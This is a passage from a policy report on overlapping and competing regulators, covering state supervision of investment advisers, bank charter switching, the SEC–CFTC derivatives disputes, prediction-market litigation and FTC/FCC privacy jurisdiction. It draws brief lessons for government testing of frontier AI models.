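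Charoenwong and colleagues tested whether good regulators were drawing out complaints by looking at where complaints had risen most. If they were, the increase should have been greatest in states with well-staffed offices. Instead it was greatest where regulators had the fewest staff per adviser, the slowest budget growth and the lowest salaries, and at firms far from the regulator's office. State regulators also appeared less likely to take disciplinary action after a complaint, although that estimate is only weakly significant. Complaints fell at firms that later grew large enough to return to the SEC.

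The comparison lacks an unaffected control group, as its authors acknowledge, because the transfer also changed the SEC's workload. If the SEC then supervised its remaining firms better than before, part of the divergence reflects that improvement. Even so, the pattern across states is hard to explain without differences in the states' capacity to supervise. State officials had campaigned for the jurisdiction, and Congress gave it to them without checking whether each office could handle the work.

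### Banks that changed regulator

Banks can also choose to change regulators. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which depends almost entirely on fees from the banks it supervises. If the bank converts to a state charter, the OCC no longer supervises it or collects fees from it. This resembles the forum-shopping model, in which a strict regulator has to consider how the burden it imposes on firms compares with its rival's.

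*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) examined whether banks got better ratings by switching charters. The data covered examinations from 1993 to 2012 of banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets. Among national banks with a mediocre rating of 3, about a third of those that kept their charters got an upgrade at the next examination, compared with two thirds of those that switched. Among state banks, about a third of those that kept their charters got an upgrade, compared with half of those that switched.

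After adjusting for the banks' finances, Rezende estimated that moving to a state charter cut a typical national bank's chance of a poor rating (3 to 5) from 12% to 5%. Moving from a state to a national charter cut it from 13% to 4%. Improvement in both directions fits better with regulators treating newcomers gently than with states simply being more lenient. If the states were simply more lenient, banks that moved to the OCC should have received worse ratings.

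However, healthier banks might be more likely to switch, especially since regulators are supposed to turn away troubled applicants. Rezende tried to remove this bias by using the regulators' fee schedules. New York's fees, for instance, jump when a bank's assets reach $50 million, so banks of nearly the same size can have quite different financial reasons to leave. With this method, Rezende estimated that switching reduced the chance of a poor rating almost to zero.

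That last figure is somewhat doubtful. The evidence that switching helps a bank avoid a poor rating is better than the evidence on how much it helps. Rezende attributed most of the difference between this figure and the simpler estimates to the model's mathematical form, not to the fees. The study also applied state fee schedules from 2013 to all twenty years. And among state banks with the top rating, those that switched were less likely to keep it, usually slipping to a 2.

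Later failures provide a separate check. If new regulators rate incoming banks too generously, recent switchers should fail more often than other banks with the same rating, and they did. With ratings and finances held equal, a bank that had switched regulators in the previous four years had a 0.74% chance of failing in a year, against 0.27% for one that had not. A given rating was therefore a less reliable sign of health in a bank that had recently switched, though this doesn't mean that switching caused the failures.

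Regulators can be generous toward newcomers without intending to be. Vineyard Bank converted to a national charter in 2006 with a good rating from the OCC, and failed in 2009. An OCC official told Treasury auditors that the agency had not known about some of the previous regulators' actions to address the bank's problems. Silverton Bank converted in 2007 and then went 17 months between full examinations, although the limit was 12. The OCC kept the bank's rating at 2 until the first full examination, then changed it to 5. In both cases the change of regulator itself created an enforcement gap, through lost information at Vineyard and a late examination at Silverton.

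Some banks switch regulators to escape scrutiny. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also supervised the insurer AIG, in 2007 while the OCC was examining its property appraisals more closely. But many banks switch for other reasons. Mergers account for a large share of charter changes. The Banking Review (2006), an FDIC journal, noted that the cost of supervision mattered more as the legal powers of state and national banks converged. A law professor told the Richmond Fed that small banks that moved to state charters after the financial crisis often wanted a regulator who was nearby and would answer the phone.

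Switching regulators can even improve supervision. Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, found that regulators seemed to specialize, so a bank changing its strategy could perform better under a regulator that suited the new one. Banks could also get away from examiners who tried to minimize their own effort. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, extended the analysis to data from 1977 to 2003. According to the Chicago Fed's (2005) summary, returns rose and measured risk hardly changed for banks that switched from 1992 onward. Yet Rosen also found that these banks were more likely to fail. Stable risk on a balance sheet can evidently coexist with dangers that appear only in a downturn, and the data end before the 2008 financial crisis.

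Regulators and Congress have since made it harder for banks to escape a regulator by switching to another. In 2009 the FFIEC, a council of federal and state bank regulators, said that these conversions must not undermine current or planned supervisory actions. Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act then restricted conversions by troubled banks, and the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) explained the procedures. Most of the switches in these studies took place under looser rules.

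### Why the findings differ

Rosen's results suggest that letting banks choose their regulator helps the banks, while Rezende's suggest that it weakens oversight. Both can be true, because the same choice can lead to higher profits and overgenerous ratings. Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature similarly arises because researchers have measured different things. They have looked at strictness, complaints, costs and joint output, and an arrangement that does well on one of these may do badly on another.

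State and federal supervisors oversaw the same state-chartered banks at the same time until a reform had them alternate examinations. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks before and after the change with similar national banks and thrifts, whose supervision had stayed much the same. Under the rotation, state-chartered banks had lower expenses, slightly higher profits, better ratings, slightly less equity and fewer reported bad loans. Removing the duplication would appear to have worked if only expenses were measured, but measuring only strictness would suggest that banks had lost some useful scrutiny.

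In *Regulatory Fragmentation* (2025), which is mainly about compliance costs, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova used the text of the Federal Register, the government's daily record of its rules and notices, to measure how far several federal agencies oversee the same issue. Companies whose business involved more fragmented issues had higher costs and lower productivity, profitability and growth. Fragmentation also discouraged new firms from entering an industry and made small ones more likely to leave. Inconsistency between agencies accounted for more of the burden than duplication did. These are private costs, and if a second agency also prevented accidents or fraud, most of that benefit would go to people outside the company and would not appear in its accounts.

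The studies also concern different relationships between regulators. In Herrera and colleagues' study, the originator could exclude a partner. The bank examiners took turns, the SEC gave up supervision of midsize investment advisers, and banks that changed charters chose their own supervisors. Only some of these arrangements involve overlap, so an average effect of overlap across all of them would mean little. A proposal to have two agencies test the same AI model is closest to the simultaneous supervision of banks before examiners began taking turns. Moving testing from one office to another would be more like the transfer of investment advisers.

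### Applying the results to frontier AI

These statistical designs need large numbers of similar firms and frequent outcomes. Frontier AI has few developers, and the events that matter most are rare and severe. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of a serious accident in any year, and a change of regulator raised that risk by 40%, the upper end of the estimate for adviser complaints, the expected number of accidents over a decade would rise from 1 to 1.4. Nobody could distinguish that increase from chance, even though the added risk might be unacceptable.

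AI developers also differ far more than small banks do, and their products change between examinations. A bank supervisor could use much the same rating scale in 2010 as in 1996, but a test of an AI model's cyber capabilities may be out of date within months. A lower score could therefore reflect a safer model, a harder test or a stricter examiner.

The findings about officials' behavior apply more readily to frontier AI, because they do not depend on the number of companies. CAISI or the NSA could be in the position of the middling originator if it had early access to a model, the other agency had better specialists, and most of the credit went to whichever agency announced a dangerous capability first. Its officials would then be tempted to withhold the model or the test results, even if they cared about the outcome. The laboratory result suggests giving the agencies more credit for what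 they achieve together, while keeping some individual credit to reward effort.

Vineyard and Silverton suggest that when responsibility for testing moves to a new office, unresolved problems can be overlooked, even if only one developer is involved, unless the old office passes on its complete file and the new one tests promptly. The transfer of investment advisers is likewise a reason to check the staff and budget of any office that gains authority over AI, including the state offices that receive incident reports, before assuming that the transfer will strengthen oversight.

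The incentive that Rezende studied applies less directly to CAISSI and the NSA, because developers' fees do not fund them as banks' fees fund the OCC. But CAISSI needs American developers' consent to test their unreleased models, and without that access it would lose much of its purpose. It could therefore have a reason to be gentle with a developer that is new to testing or might withdraw, much as a bank regulator might with a bank. The NSA has less reason to be gentle because developers cannot opt out of its assessments, though losing early access would hurt it too.

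To learn more about AI oversight without waiting for accidents, governments could give two testing offices the same model, with faults planted by a third party, and compare what each office finds. A few dozen faults would show whether the offices tend to miss the same ones, which is the evidence most important to Landau's argument for duplication. The exercise would not show how the offices behave when a real company objects or a real failure threatens their reputations. The evidence on that is mostly historical, and the record of regulators' rivalry over derivatives is unusually long.

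## Derivatives: fifty years of rivalry between the SEC and the CFTC

The SEC regulates stocks and other securities, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Since 1975 they have argued in letters, courtrooms and congressional hearings over products that have features of both. Much of the argument is on the public record, so readers can trace how an unclear statute led to lawsuits, how the lawsuits led to a truce, and what harm the truce did.

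Case histories can show what happened and often why, but not what would have happened otherwise, for example if there had been one financial regulator in the 1990s instead of two. People who rely on them will also tend to overestimate how often agencies fight, because famous fights get too much attention and agencies that settle a boundary question by telephone leave historians little to write about. In *Testimony of Annette L. Nazareth* (1999), the SEC's director of market regulation told Congress that the agency had worked on nearly 70 proposals for stock-index futures since 1983 and had formally objected to one. The proposal it objected to went to court and is the one people cite. The histories of privacy and medical software have the same limits.

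### Futures, options and swaps

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat, a share or an interest rate. In a *future*, two parties agree today on the price of a sale that will take place on a set date. A farmer who sells wheat futures at $6 a bushel ends up with about $6 whether the market price at harvest is $5 or $7. An *option* gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price. A *swap* is usually a private contract in which two parties exchange payments over time, such as fixed interest payments for variable ones. In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a borrower defaults.

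A contract's legal category determines its regulator, but contracts in different categories can produce nearly the same gains and losses. Suppose an investor buys an option to purchase a share at $100 and sells someone else the right to make the investor buy the share at $100. If the share ends at $110, the investor gains $10 on the first option. If it ends at $90, the investor loses $10 on the second. Apart from fees, a future at $100 would have produced the same result. An exchange that cannot offer one kind of contract can therefore often build the same bet out of another.

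### The 1974 act and the first lawsuits

Congress created the CFTC in response to an enforcement gap. It had banned options on certain farm products in 1936, but the ban did not cover coffee, silver or platinum. In 1971, a 26-year-old trader named Goldstein started selling options on such commodities with $800 and nothing to back them (Hoffman 1995, *Decreasing the Costs of Jurisdictional Gridlock*). By 1973, Goldstein had left $85 million in unpaid options.

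Congress created the CFTC the next year. It widened the legal definition of a commodity to cover almost anything and gave the new agency exclusive jurisdiction over futures. It also wrote that, with some exceptions, the act would not limit the SEC's existing authority. These provisions conflicted as soon as someone wanted to trade a future on a security. Roderick Hills, then the SEC's chair, pointed out in 1975 that even a share of General Motors was literally a "commodity" under the new definition.

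The first dispute was over mortgage-backed certificates guaranteed by the Government National Mortgage Association (GNMA, or "Ginnie Mae"). In 1975 the CFTC let the Chicago Board of Trade offer futures on them. The SEC objected that a future on a security was itself a security, and the CFTC replied that it had exclusive jurisdiction over all futures. In 1981 the SEC allowed the Chicago Board Options Exchange to trade options on the same certificates. The Board of Trade, whose futures would have competed with the options, sued. In 1982 the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that the SEC had no power to approve the options, because they too fell within the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction.

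The Board of Trade, an exchange, brought this case, not the CFTC. The exchange was defending its own product, and the CFTC's jurisdiction gave it a convenient argument.

### A truce that banned a product

While the court was considering the case, the agencies' chairs, John Shad of the SEC and Philip Johnson of the CFTC, negotiated a settlement. The Shad-Johnson Accord gave the SEC authority over options on securities, including stocks and stock indexes, and gave the CFTC authority over futures on broad stock indexes. It banned futures on single stocks and on narrow indexes, such as one covering a few companies in the same industry.

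Congress made the Accord law in January 1983, with one substantial change. It let the SEC veto a stock-index future, whereas the agencies had proposed only that the CFTC consult the SEC before approving one.

Both agencies described the ban as temporary, pending a joint study. Nobody ever did the study, and the ban lasted almost 18 years. GAO's *CFTC and SEC* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, recorded the SEC's explanation that more urgent work took priority after the market falls of 1987 and 1989.

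There was a policy argument for the ban. The SEC feared that trading would move from stocks to futures, where the rules were weaker. Futures traders put down a much smaller deposit, called margin, than stock investors did. With $1,000, an investor could hold $2,000 of stock at a 50% margin or $10,000 of futures at a 10% margin, so a 5% fall in price would cost $100 on the stock and $500 on the futures. Futures law also lacked the broad prohibition on insider trading that applied to stocks. Nazareth warned of a "race to the lowest level of regulation" as exchanges competed for customers choosing where to trade.

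However, officials on each side told GAO that single-stock futures could be allowed if the right agency regulated them. The SEC and the securities exchanges would accept them under securities law, while the futures exchanges wanted them under commodities law. The ban let the agencies avoid choosing between the two. The dispute was largely about turf, but the choice of statute would also determine the rules on margin and insider trading.

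### Index participations and the cost of delay

The Accord did not cover products invented later. In 1989 the SEC allowed several securities exchanges to trade "index participations", contracts that tracked the value of a basket of stocks and had no expiry date. The futures exchanges sued. The appeals court in Chicago compared its task to deciding "whether tetrahedrons belong in square or round holes", and concluded that the contracts had features of both securities and futures. Under the 1974 act, that was enough to give the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over them. The securities exchanges had to stop trading them.

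The Toronto Stock Exchange began trading a similar product in the same period, and Hoffman used this to argue that the agencies' rivalry was driving financial innovation abroad. But American investors got a substitute in 1993, when the American Stock Exchange launched a fund that tracked the S&P 500 index and was plainly a security. Funds of this type later became very popular. The dispute seems to have delayed the idea by a few years and changed its legal form.

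Hoffman also noted that America's share of world futures trading fell from 80% to less than 50% between 1986 and 1991. The decline is weaker evidence, because France, Germany and Japan were starting or expanding futures markets in those years and would have gained share under any American regulator.

GAO found that close substitutes for the banned single-stock futures were widely traded. American exchanges offered options on more than 2,600 individual stocks, and nine foreign exchanges traded futures on at least 189 foreign stocks. Dealers had also written equity swaps, which can imitate a future on almost any stock. These swaps had a face value of about $146 billion worldwide at the end of 1998. Investors could therefore still make these bets, and the ban mainly kept American futures exchanges from selling them.

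The ban also created a legal risk for equity swaps. If a court decided that a swap was a future on a single stock, the contract would be illegal and unenforceable, so the losing party might not have to pay. Few people in 1982 could have intended a rule about exchange trading to threaten private contracts.

The SEC's veto is harder to assess. The SEC formally objected to one of nearly 70 proposals, for futures on the Dow Jones utility and transportation indexes. Nazareth cited the objection as proof that the Accord worked, while the futures exchanges cited it as proof that the Accord was "unworkable". The appeals court overturned it later in 1999. The single objection suggests that the agencies usually cooperated, but SEC staff also asked for changes to proposed contracts informally, and the count excludes any ideas that exchanges dropped because they feared an objection.

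### Joint regulation and the closure of OneChicago

In 2000 the agencies agreed to lift the ban and regulate the products together, and Congress wrote the arrangement into the Commodity Futures Modernization Act that December. The CFTC's synopsis of the deal describes the detailed rules this required. An exchange would register fully with its main regulator and file a notice with the other. Both agencies could inspect the exchange and would receive its rule changes. Margins had to be at least as high as those on comparable options.

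The agencies also needed a formula to separate broad indexes, which stayed with the CFTC alone, from narrow ones. One version required a broad index to have at least ten stocks, with no stock above 30% of the index's weight and the top five no more than 60% together. It also set a minimum trading volume for the smallest components. Jurisdiction over an index could thus depend on share prices, since a rise in one company's stock might push it past the 30% limit.

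Single-stock futures began trading on two new exchanges in November 2002. One closed in 2004. The other, OneChicago, was a joint venture of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the Board of Trade and the Board Options Exchange, so the opponents in the GNMA lawsuit had become partners. It never attracted much business and closed in September 2020. A month later, when no American exchange offered single-stock futures any longer, the SEC and the CFTC lowered the minimum margin on them from 20% to 15%, a change they had proposed in 2019.

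Joint regulation probably contributed to this failure. The margin rule removed much of the price advantage that futures usually have, and the agencies were slow to change it because both had to agree. But demand may have been modest anyway, because American investors already had a large options market by 2002, and GAO had found that single-stock futures made up less than 1% of foreign futures trading in 1998. In India, though, single-stock futures became very popular after their introduction in 2001. They might have done better in the United States if they had started earlier, before options were so well established.

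### How swaps escaped both agencies

The swaps market developed largely outside this dispute, through private contracts between banks and other large institutions. In 1993 the CFTC exempted most swaps from its rules. In May 1998 its chair, Brooksley Born, published a request for comment on whether the exemption was still appropriate. She asked whether the market needed more disclosure, record-keeping or protection against fraud, but proposed no new rules.

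On the same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan and SEC chair Arthur Levitt issued a joint statement expressing "grave concerns" and questioning whether the CFTC had jurisdiction. That September, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held very large positions in swaps, nearly collapsed, and the New York Fed arranged a rescue by private banks. Congress nonetheless barred the CFTC in October from issuing new swap rules for six months, and Born left the agency in 1999.

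The Modernization Act then removed most swaps between large institutions from the CFTC's jurisdiction. It also stopped the SEC from writing rules for swaps based on securities, although the SEC could still act against fraud and insider trading. Neither market regulator could now require swap dealers to hold capital or collateral.

Turf competition certainly played a part in this. The SEC had proposed its own lighter rules for derivatives dealers in December 1997, so Born's inquiry entered an area the SEC was already trying to organize. The Federal Reserve supervised the companies that owned many of the largest dealers, so the inquiry also came close to what Downs would call the Fed's heartland.

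The clearest evidence is in Nazareth's testimony. The SEC wanted Congress to *exclude* securities-based swaps from the CFTC's statute rather than write the CFTC's existing *exemption* into law. Either would have let institutions trade swaps without CFTC supervision, but the SEC worried that an exemption would imply that swaps had been futures all along. The CFTC could then claim exclusive jurisdiction over them. The agencies could have had this dispute even if they agreed on how to treat swaps.

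However, belief in deregulation explains more of the outcome than rivalry between the agencies does. Greenspan told Congress in 1998 that professionals negotiating privately did not need this kind of regulation, and the Federal Reserve did not ask to regulate swaps itself. In November 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, unanimously recommended excluding most swaps from the CFTC's statute. Born's successor, William Rainer, signed the recommendation for the CFTC. An agency guarding its territory would not normally give up a large and growing market willingly. Phil Gramm, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, then pressed for language to keep the SEC from regulating swaps as well.

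The 2000 statute also responded to a legitimate legal worry. Parties to trillions of dollars of swaps wanted to be sure that no court would declare their contracts illegal futures. But Congress could have removed this doubt while still requiring dealers to report trades or post collateral, so the worry doesn't explain why the statute left so little oversight.

A single merged regulator would probably have reached much the same result, given who was in office. Rivalry mattered more at the start, when it helped turn a request for information into a challenge to one agency's authority. The other regulators could have welcomed the inquiry and argued against regulation after the answers came in.

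### AIG and the thrift regulator

The best-known damage from this gap occurred at American International Group (AIG), an insurer. A subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps that protected banks against losses on debt, including securities backed by risky mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that AIG's credit default swaps grew from $20 billion in 2002 to $533 billion in 2007. AIG generally did not have to put up collateral when it sold the swaps. When mortgage securities lost value and AIG's own credit rating fell, banks demanded collateral that AIG could not supply. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion in September 2008, and total government commitments later reached about $182 billion.

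AIG did have a federal supervisor for the whole group, the Office of Thrift Supervision, because it owned a small savings bank, or thrift, which made it a thrift holding company. In 2009 an official of that office admitted to Congress that the office should have made AIG stop selling credit default swaps and reduce its holdings before December 2005. The office had legal authority over the parent company, but its staff mostly knew about mortgage lenders, and the thrift was a tiny part of AIG.

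The law kept the market regulators from overseeing the contracts, and the agency with authority over the company either did not understand the danger or did not press the point. The available record doesn't show that AIG bought a thrift to escape a stricter regulator of its swaps, and most of those swaps had no stricter regulator.

It is also uncertain whether continuing Born's inquiry would have saved AIG. The CFTC would have needed to write rules, defend them in court and keep them through several changes of leadership, all before AIG sold most of its mortgage swaps in the mid-2000s. Those swaps depended on securities, so the SEC might well have claimed jurisdiction over them. Better derivatives rules also would not have stopped AIG's life insurance subsidiaries, which state regulators supervised, from losing billions more by lending out securities and investing the proceeds in mortgage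 debt.

### Dodd-Frank divides the market again

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and ended most of the exclusion for swaps. It kept the SEC and the CFTC separate and divided swaps between them, along much the same line as the Accord had divided futures and options. The SEC regulates credit default swaps on a single company's debt, and the CFTC regulates those on a broad index of companies' debts. The agencies share jurisdiction over some mixed products, and a bank that deals in both kinds of swap has to register with both agencies.

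The SEC and the CFTC took until July 2012 to jointly define swaps and security-based swaps. Swap dealers began registering with the CFTC at the end of that year, but dealers in security-based swaps did not have to register with the SEC until the autumn of 2021. For nearly nine years, a bank could face dealer rules on a swap tied to an index of companies' debts but not on a swap tied to the debt of one company in that index.

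Rivalry between the agencies is only one possible reason for the delay. The SEC's part of the swap market was small, probably around 5% by face value, and Dodd-Frank had given it dozens of other rules to write. It could also reasonably wait to learn from the CFTC's experience. But dividing the market left a gap even without any ill will between the agencies, because a single agency overseeing the whole market would have had little reason to cover 95% of it and leave the rest for another nine years.

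### The committees and exchanges behind the agencies

People have proposed merging the SEC and the CFTC almost since the CFTC began. The usual explanation for why they remain separate is that they answer to different congressional committees. Futures began with crops, so the House and Senate Agriculture Committees oversee the CFTC. The Senate Banking Committee and, since 2001, the House Financial Services Committee oversee the SEC. A merger would require some members of Congress to give up jurisdiction that brings them influence, hearings and campaign donations from the financial industry.

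Hoffman quotes the securities scholars Louis Loss and Joel Seligman, who thought serious reform "highly unlikely" while different congressional committees oversaw the SEC and the CFTC. Hoffman still thought the new Republican majority of 1995 offered the best chance of a merger since 1974. Republicans held the House for the next 12 years without passing one. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson proposed a merger in March 2008, but Congress did not approve it, even after the financial crisis that autumn. Other explanations are possible, including real differences between the two markets, but the committee explanation fits Congress's decision to abolish the thrift regulator, since the same committees oversaw that regulator and the agencies that took over its work.

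For about 25 years, the futures exchanges defended the CFTC's jurisdiction and the securities exchanges defended the SEC's. They did so over mortgage certificates, index participations and single-stock futures, which suggests a lasting alliance. When the Chicago Mercantile Exchange proposed reorganizing financial regulation in 1993, it put futures and similar standardized contracts under a division that Hoffman thought would closely resemble the CFTC. Options on securities would have moved from the SEC to a separate division for investment securities.

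But the futures exchanges wanted their ally, the CFTC, to have a large territory and regulate it lightly. According to Nazareth, they were asking Congress in 1999 to let them trade new products and write more of their own rules without the CFTC's approval. The alliance brought the CFTC support in Congress but made it dependent on the businesses it oversaw.

### The memorandum of March 2026

By the 2020s the main dispute was over crypto-assets, which can resemble both securities and commodities. *How SEC And CFTC Are Attempting To End Their 'Turf War'* (Riely, Boyle and Sadeghi, 2026) describes firms that faced parallel investigations and conflicting demands over the same conduct. The SEC brought 125 crypto-related enforcement actions between April 2021 and December 2024, and such cases made up almost half of the CFTC's enforcement docket in the 2023 fiscal year. The overlap coincided with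 a great deal of enforcement, but the quality of that enforcement is open to question, since companies complained that they learned the rules only when an agency sued them.

On March 11, 2026, the SEC and CFTC signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) in which they agreed to "reject a 'turf war' mentality", define products jointly, share data and coordinate examinations of firms they both regulate. They also aim to consult at the start of any investigation where their jurisdictions may overlap. The memorandum replaces one from 2018 that dealt mainly with sharing information about swaps. *Documenting Harmony* (2026) noted that the agencies might eventually share the SEC's headquarters.

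The memorandum is not legally binding and changes neither agency's jurisdiction. Each agency can still decide whether to share any piece of information. So the statutory cause of the rivalry remains, and the agreement depends on goodwill between the agencies' leaders. That goodwill exists for now. President Trump appointed both chairs, and the CFTC's, Michael Selig, was previously chief counsel of the SEC's crypto task force, according to the biography accompanying Selig's (2026) congressional testimony.

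The agencies also agree on policy. Their memorandum endorses a "minimum effective dose" of regulation and promises not to make rules through enforcement. Because the agencies currently have little to disagree about, the memorandum is a poor test of whether they have stopped competing for turf. A better test would be a crypto product that one agency wanted to restrict and the other wanted to allow. Agreements like this have a mixed record in other fields too.

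### The CFTC against the states

While the CFTC was settling its disputes with the SEC, it was entering a larger one with the states over prediction markets. People use these markets to trade *event contracts*, which pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if something happens. If a $1 contract on a football team's victory costs 60 cents, traders collectively put the team's chances at about 60%. Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets, holds a federal license as a futures exchange. State officials say many of its sports contracts are bets covered by state gambling law.

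Kalshi's defense depends on the legislation from the earlier disputes. Dodd-Frank's definition of a swap includes contracts that pay out on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". If a contract on a football game is a swap, it falls under the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction, and Kalshi argues that federal law then preempts state gambling law. This argument has some historical support, since Nazareth told Congress in 1999 that lawmakers had designed exclusive jurisdiction partly to preempt state gambling laws. But those lawmakers were concerned with commodity futures, and in 1974 they were probably not thinking of bets on football.

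The CFTC has not always supported Kalshi. In 2023 it blocked the company's contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi won in a federal trial court, and the CFTC appealed. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, after the change of administration, and in February 2026 withdrew a 2024 proposal to restrict more kinds of event contract. It cited the states' actions and the litigation over its exclusive jurisdiction as reasons to reconsider.

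The CFTC then began suing states, and had sued nine by late June (CBS News, *Some states want to regulate prediction markets. Should the feds let them?*). In October it sued Utah, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). The federal government and the CFTC sued Arkansas on November 12 (Romero, 2026, *Feds and CFTC sue Arkansas over prediction market crackdown*). The CFTC also sued Louisiana that month and called the state's own legal challenge "naked lawfare and a cynical political stunt" (Bulusu, 2026, *CFTC revisits 'Supremacy Clause' to block Louisiana's prediction market ban*).

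Federal appeals courts disagree about whether state law applies to Kalshi's contracts. The court that covers New Jersey sided with Kalshi in April 2026, according to *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, which covers much of the West, ruled the other way, and by November three appeals courts had split two to one. New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to take its case. Ohio, 38 other states, the District of Columbia, the National Football League and a Native American tribe support the request, according to *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026). *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a complaint to the Court from two associations of gaming regulators that state law cannot apply to a Kalshi contract in New Jersey but can apply to the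 same contract elsewhere.

Two other petitions are pending. Garman warns in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions* that one of the three would not let the Court decide whether Congress expressly preempted state law, which could leave the dispute only partly resolved.

Meanwhile the CFTC has been writing its position into its rules. In October it proposed to codify its authority over contracts on sports, politics and culture, which it regards as beyond the states' reach, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. It also excluded licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that this rule took effect on publication. Without such an exception, a definition broad enough to include Kalshi's sports contracts might also include ordinary sports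 bets. As a result, two people can put money on the same team in the same game, one under federal rules and the other under state rules, depending on which company takes the money.

This is close to the forum-shopping model, in which a company changes its regulator by changing the legal form of its product. The alliance between company and agency also resembles the older one between the CFTC and the futures exchanges. But turf is only part of the explanation. Many states disagree with the CFTC about policy and want to ban or restrict contracts that it wants to allow. States that license gambling also have tax revenue to protect. The CFTC's change of position followed a presidential election, so the White House's preferences may matter more than the agency's ambitions.

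The dispute continued in December. On December 4 the CFTC approved a final rule on event contracts that involve certain listed activities (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). By statute these activities include terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, and the CFTC may prohibit contracts on them that it finds contrary to the public interest. By December 8 Kalshi had conceded that the appeals courts disagree, but had asked the Supreme Court to wait for the CFTC's new rule before taking the case (ReadWrite, *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait*, 2026). Kalshi presumably expects its regulator's rule to strengthen its argument against the states.

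## Privacy: the FTC, the FCC, the states and Europe's lead regulators

The legal category of American internet service determines its regulator, as it does for derivatives. Reclassifying broadband in 2015 moved responsibility for broadband privacy from the FTC to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and a later reclassification moved it back. In Europe, a company's privacy regulator depends mainly on where the company runs its European business, so companies have some say in who regulates them.

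### The common-carrier exemption

The FTC is the main federal privacy agency, although Congress has never given it a general privacy law to enforce. It relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", so the FTC can sue a company that breaks its own privacy promises.

Section 5 of the FTC Act exempts *common carriers*, businesses such as railroads and telephone companies that must serve the whole public on fair terms. Another agency already regulated them when Congress passed the act in 1914, and Congress wanted to avoid conflict between the two agencies, according to the Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. AT&T Mobility LLC* (2018). The FCC took over regulation of the telephone companies in 1934.

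Before 2015 the FCC did not treat broadband as common carriage, so the FTC could act against providers. In October 2014 it sued AT&T for slowing the connections of customers who had paid for "unlimited" mobile data. AT&T had been slowing their connections since 2011 once they passed a usage limit, whether or not the network was busy.

While that case was pending, the FCC reclassified broadband as common carriage, mainly to protect net neutrality, the principle that providers should not block or favor particular websites. The change also took broadband service away from the FTC and brought it under the Communications Act's privacy section, which Congress had written for telephone companies. In a memorandum of understanding that November, the two agencies agreed that the FTC could still act on carriers' other businesses.

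In August 2016 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel disagreed, ruling that the exemption depended on a company's status, so the FTC could not act against anything a common carrier did. But the FCC's authority extended only to communications. If a phone company also sold home-security cameras and lied about who could watch the footage, neither agency might have been able to sue. Both agencies recognized this potential gap, according to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Decision Provides Critical Win to FTC*.

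The panel's ruling lost its force in May 2017, when the full court agreed to rehear the case. In February 2018 the full court held that the exemption covers only a company's common-carrier activities. It also defended overlap between regulators, saying that "two cops on the beat is nothing unusual". AT&T settled for $60 million in 2019, five years after the FTC sued.

Which agency handled the case mattered to customers because, as the Ninth Circuit noted, the FCC cannot seek refunds for consumers and can penalize conduct only from the previous year. If the FTC had lost its case, the government could not have recovered money for customers whose service AT&T slowed between 2011 and 2014.

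### The privacy rules that Congress repealed

In October 2016 the FCC adopted privacy rules that would have required broadband providers to get customers' consent before using or sharing sensitive data such as browsing histories. Providers complained that websites collected the same data under the FTC's looser approach. Congress repealed the rules in March 2017, by 50 votes to 48 in the Senate and 215 to 205 in the House, and President Trump signed the repeal on April 3.

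The repeal of the FCC's 2016 privacy order had a modest immediate effect because few of the rules were in force yet, according to Kelley Drye's *Congress Repeals FCC 2016 Privacy Order via Congressional Review Act* (2017). The longer-term effect was larger. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the repeal also prohibited the FCC from issuing substantially the same rules again.

Broadband providers still had to follow the Communications Act. But the FCC was the only federal agency that could enforce it against them, and its new chair, Ajit Pai, had voted against the rules. In December 2017 the FCC voted to return broadband to its old category, and the change took effect the following June. The FCC tried to reverse this in 2024, but a federal appeals court blocked the new order before it took effect and struck it down in January 2025.

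| Period | What the FTC could act on | What the FCC could act on |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2015 | Broadband and carriers' other non-telephone businesses | Telephone privacy; limited authority over broadband |
| June 2015 to August 2016 | Carriers' other businesses, but not broadband | Telephone and broadband privacy |
| August 2016 to May 2017, in the Ninth Circuit | Nothing a common carrier did | Telephone and broadband privacy, but not carriers' unrelated businesses |
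| May 2017 to June 2018 | Carriers' other businesses, but not broadband | Telephone and broadband privacy, without the 2016 rules |
| Since June 2018 | Broadband and carriers' other non-telephone businesses | Telephone privacy; limited authority over broadband |

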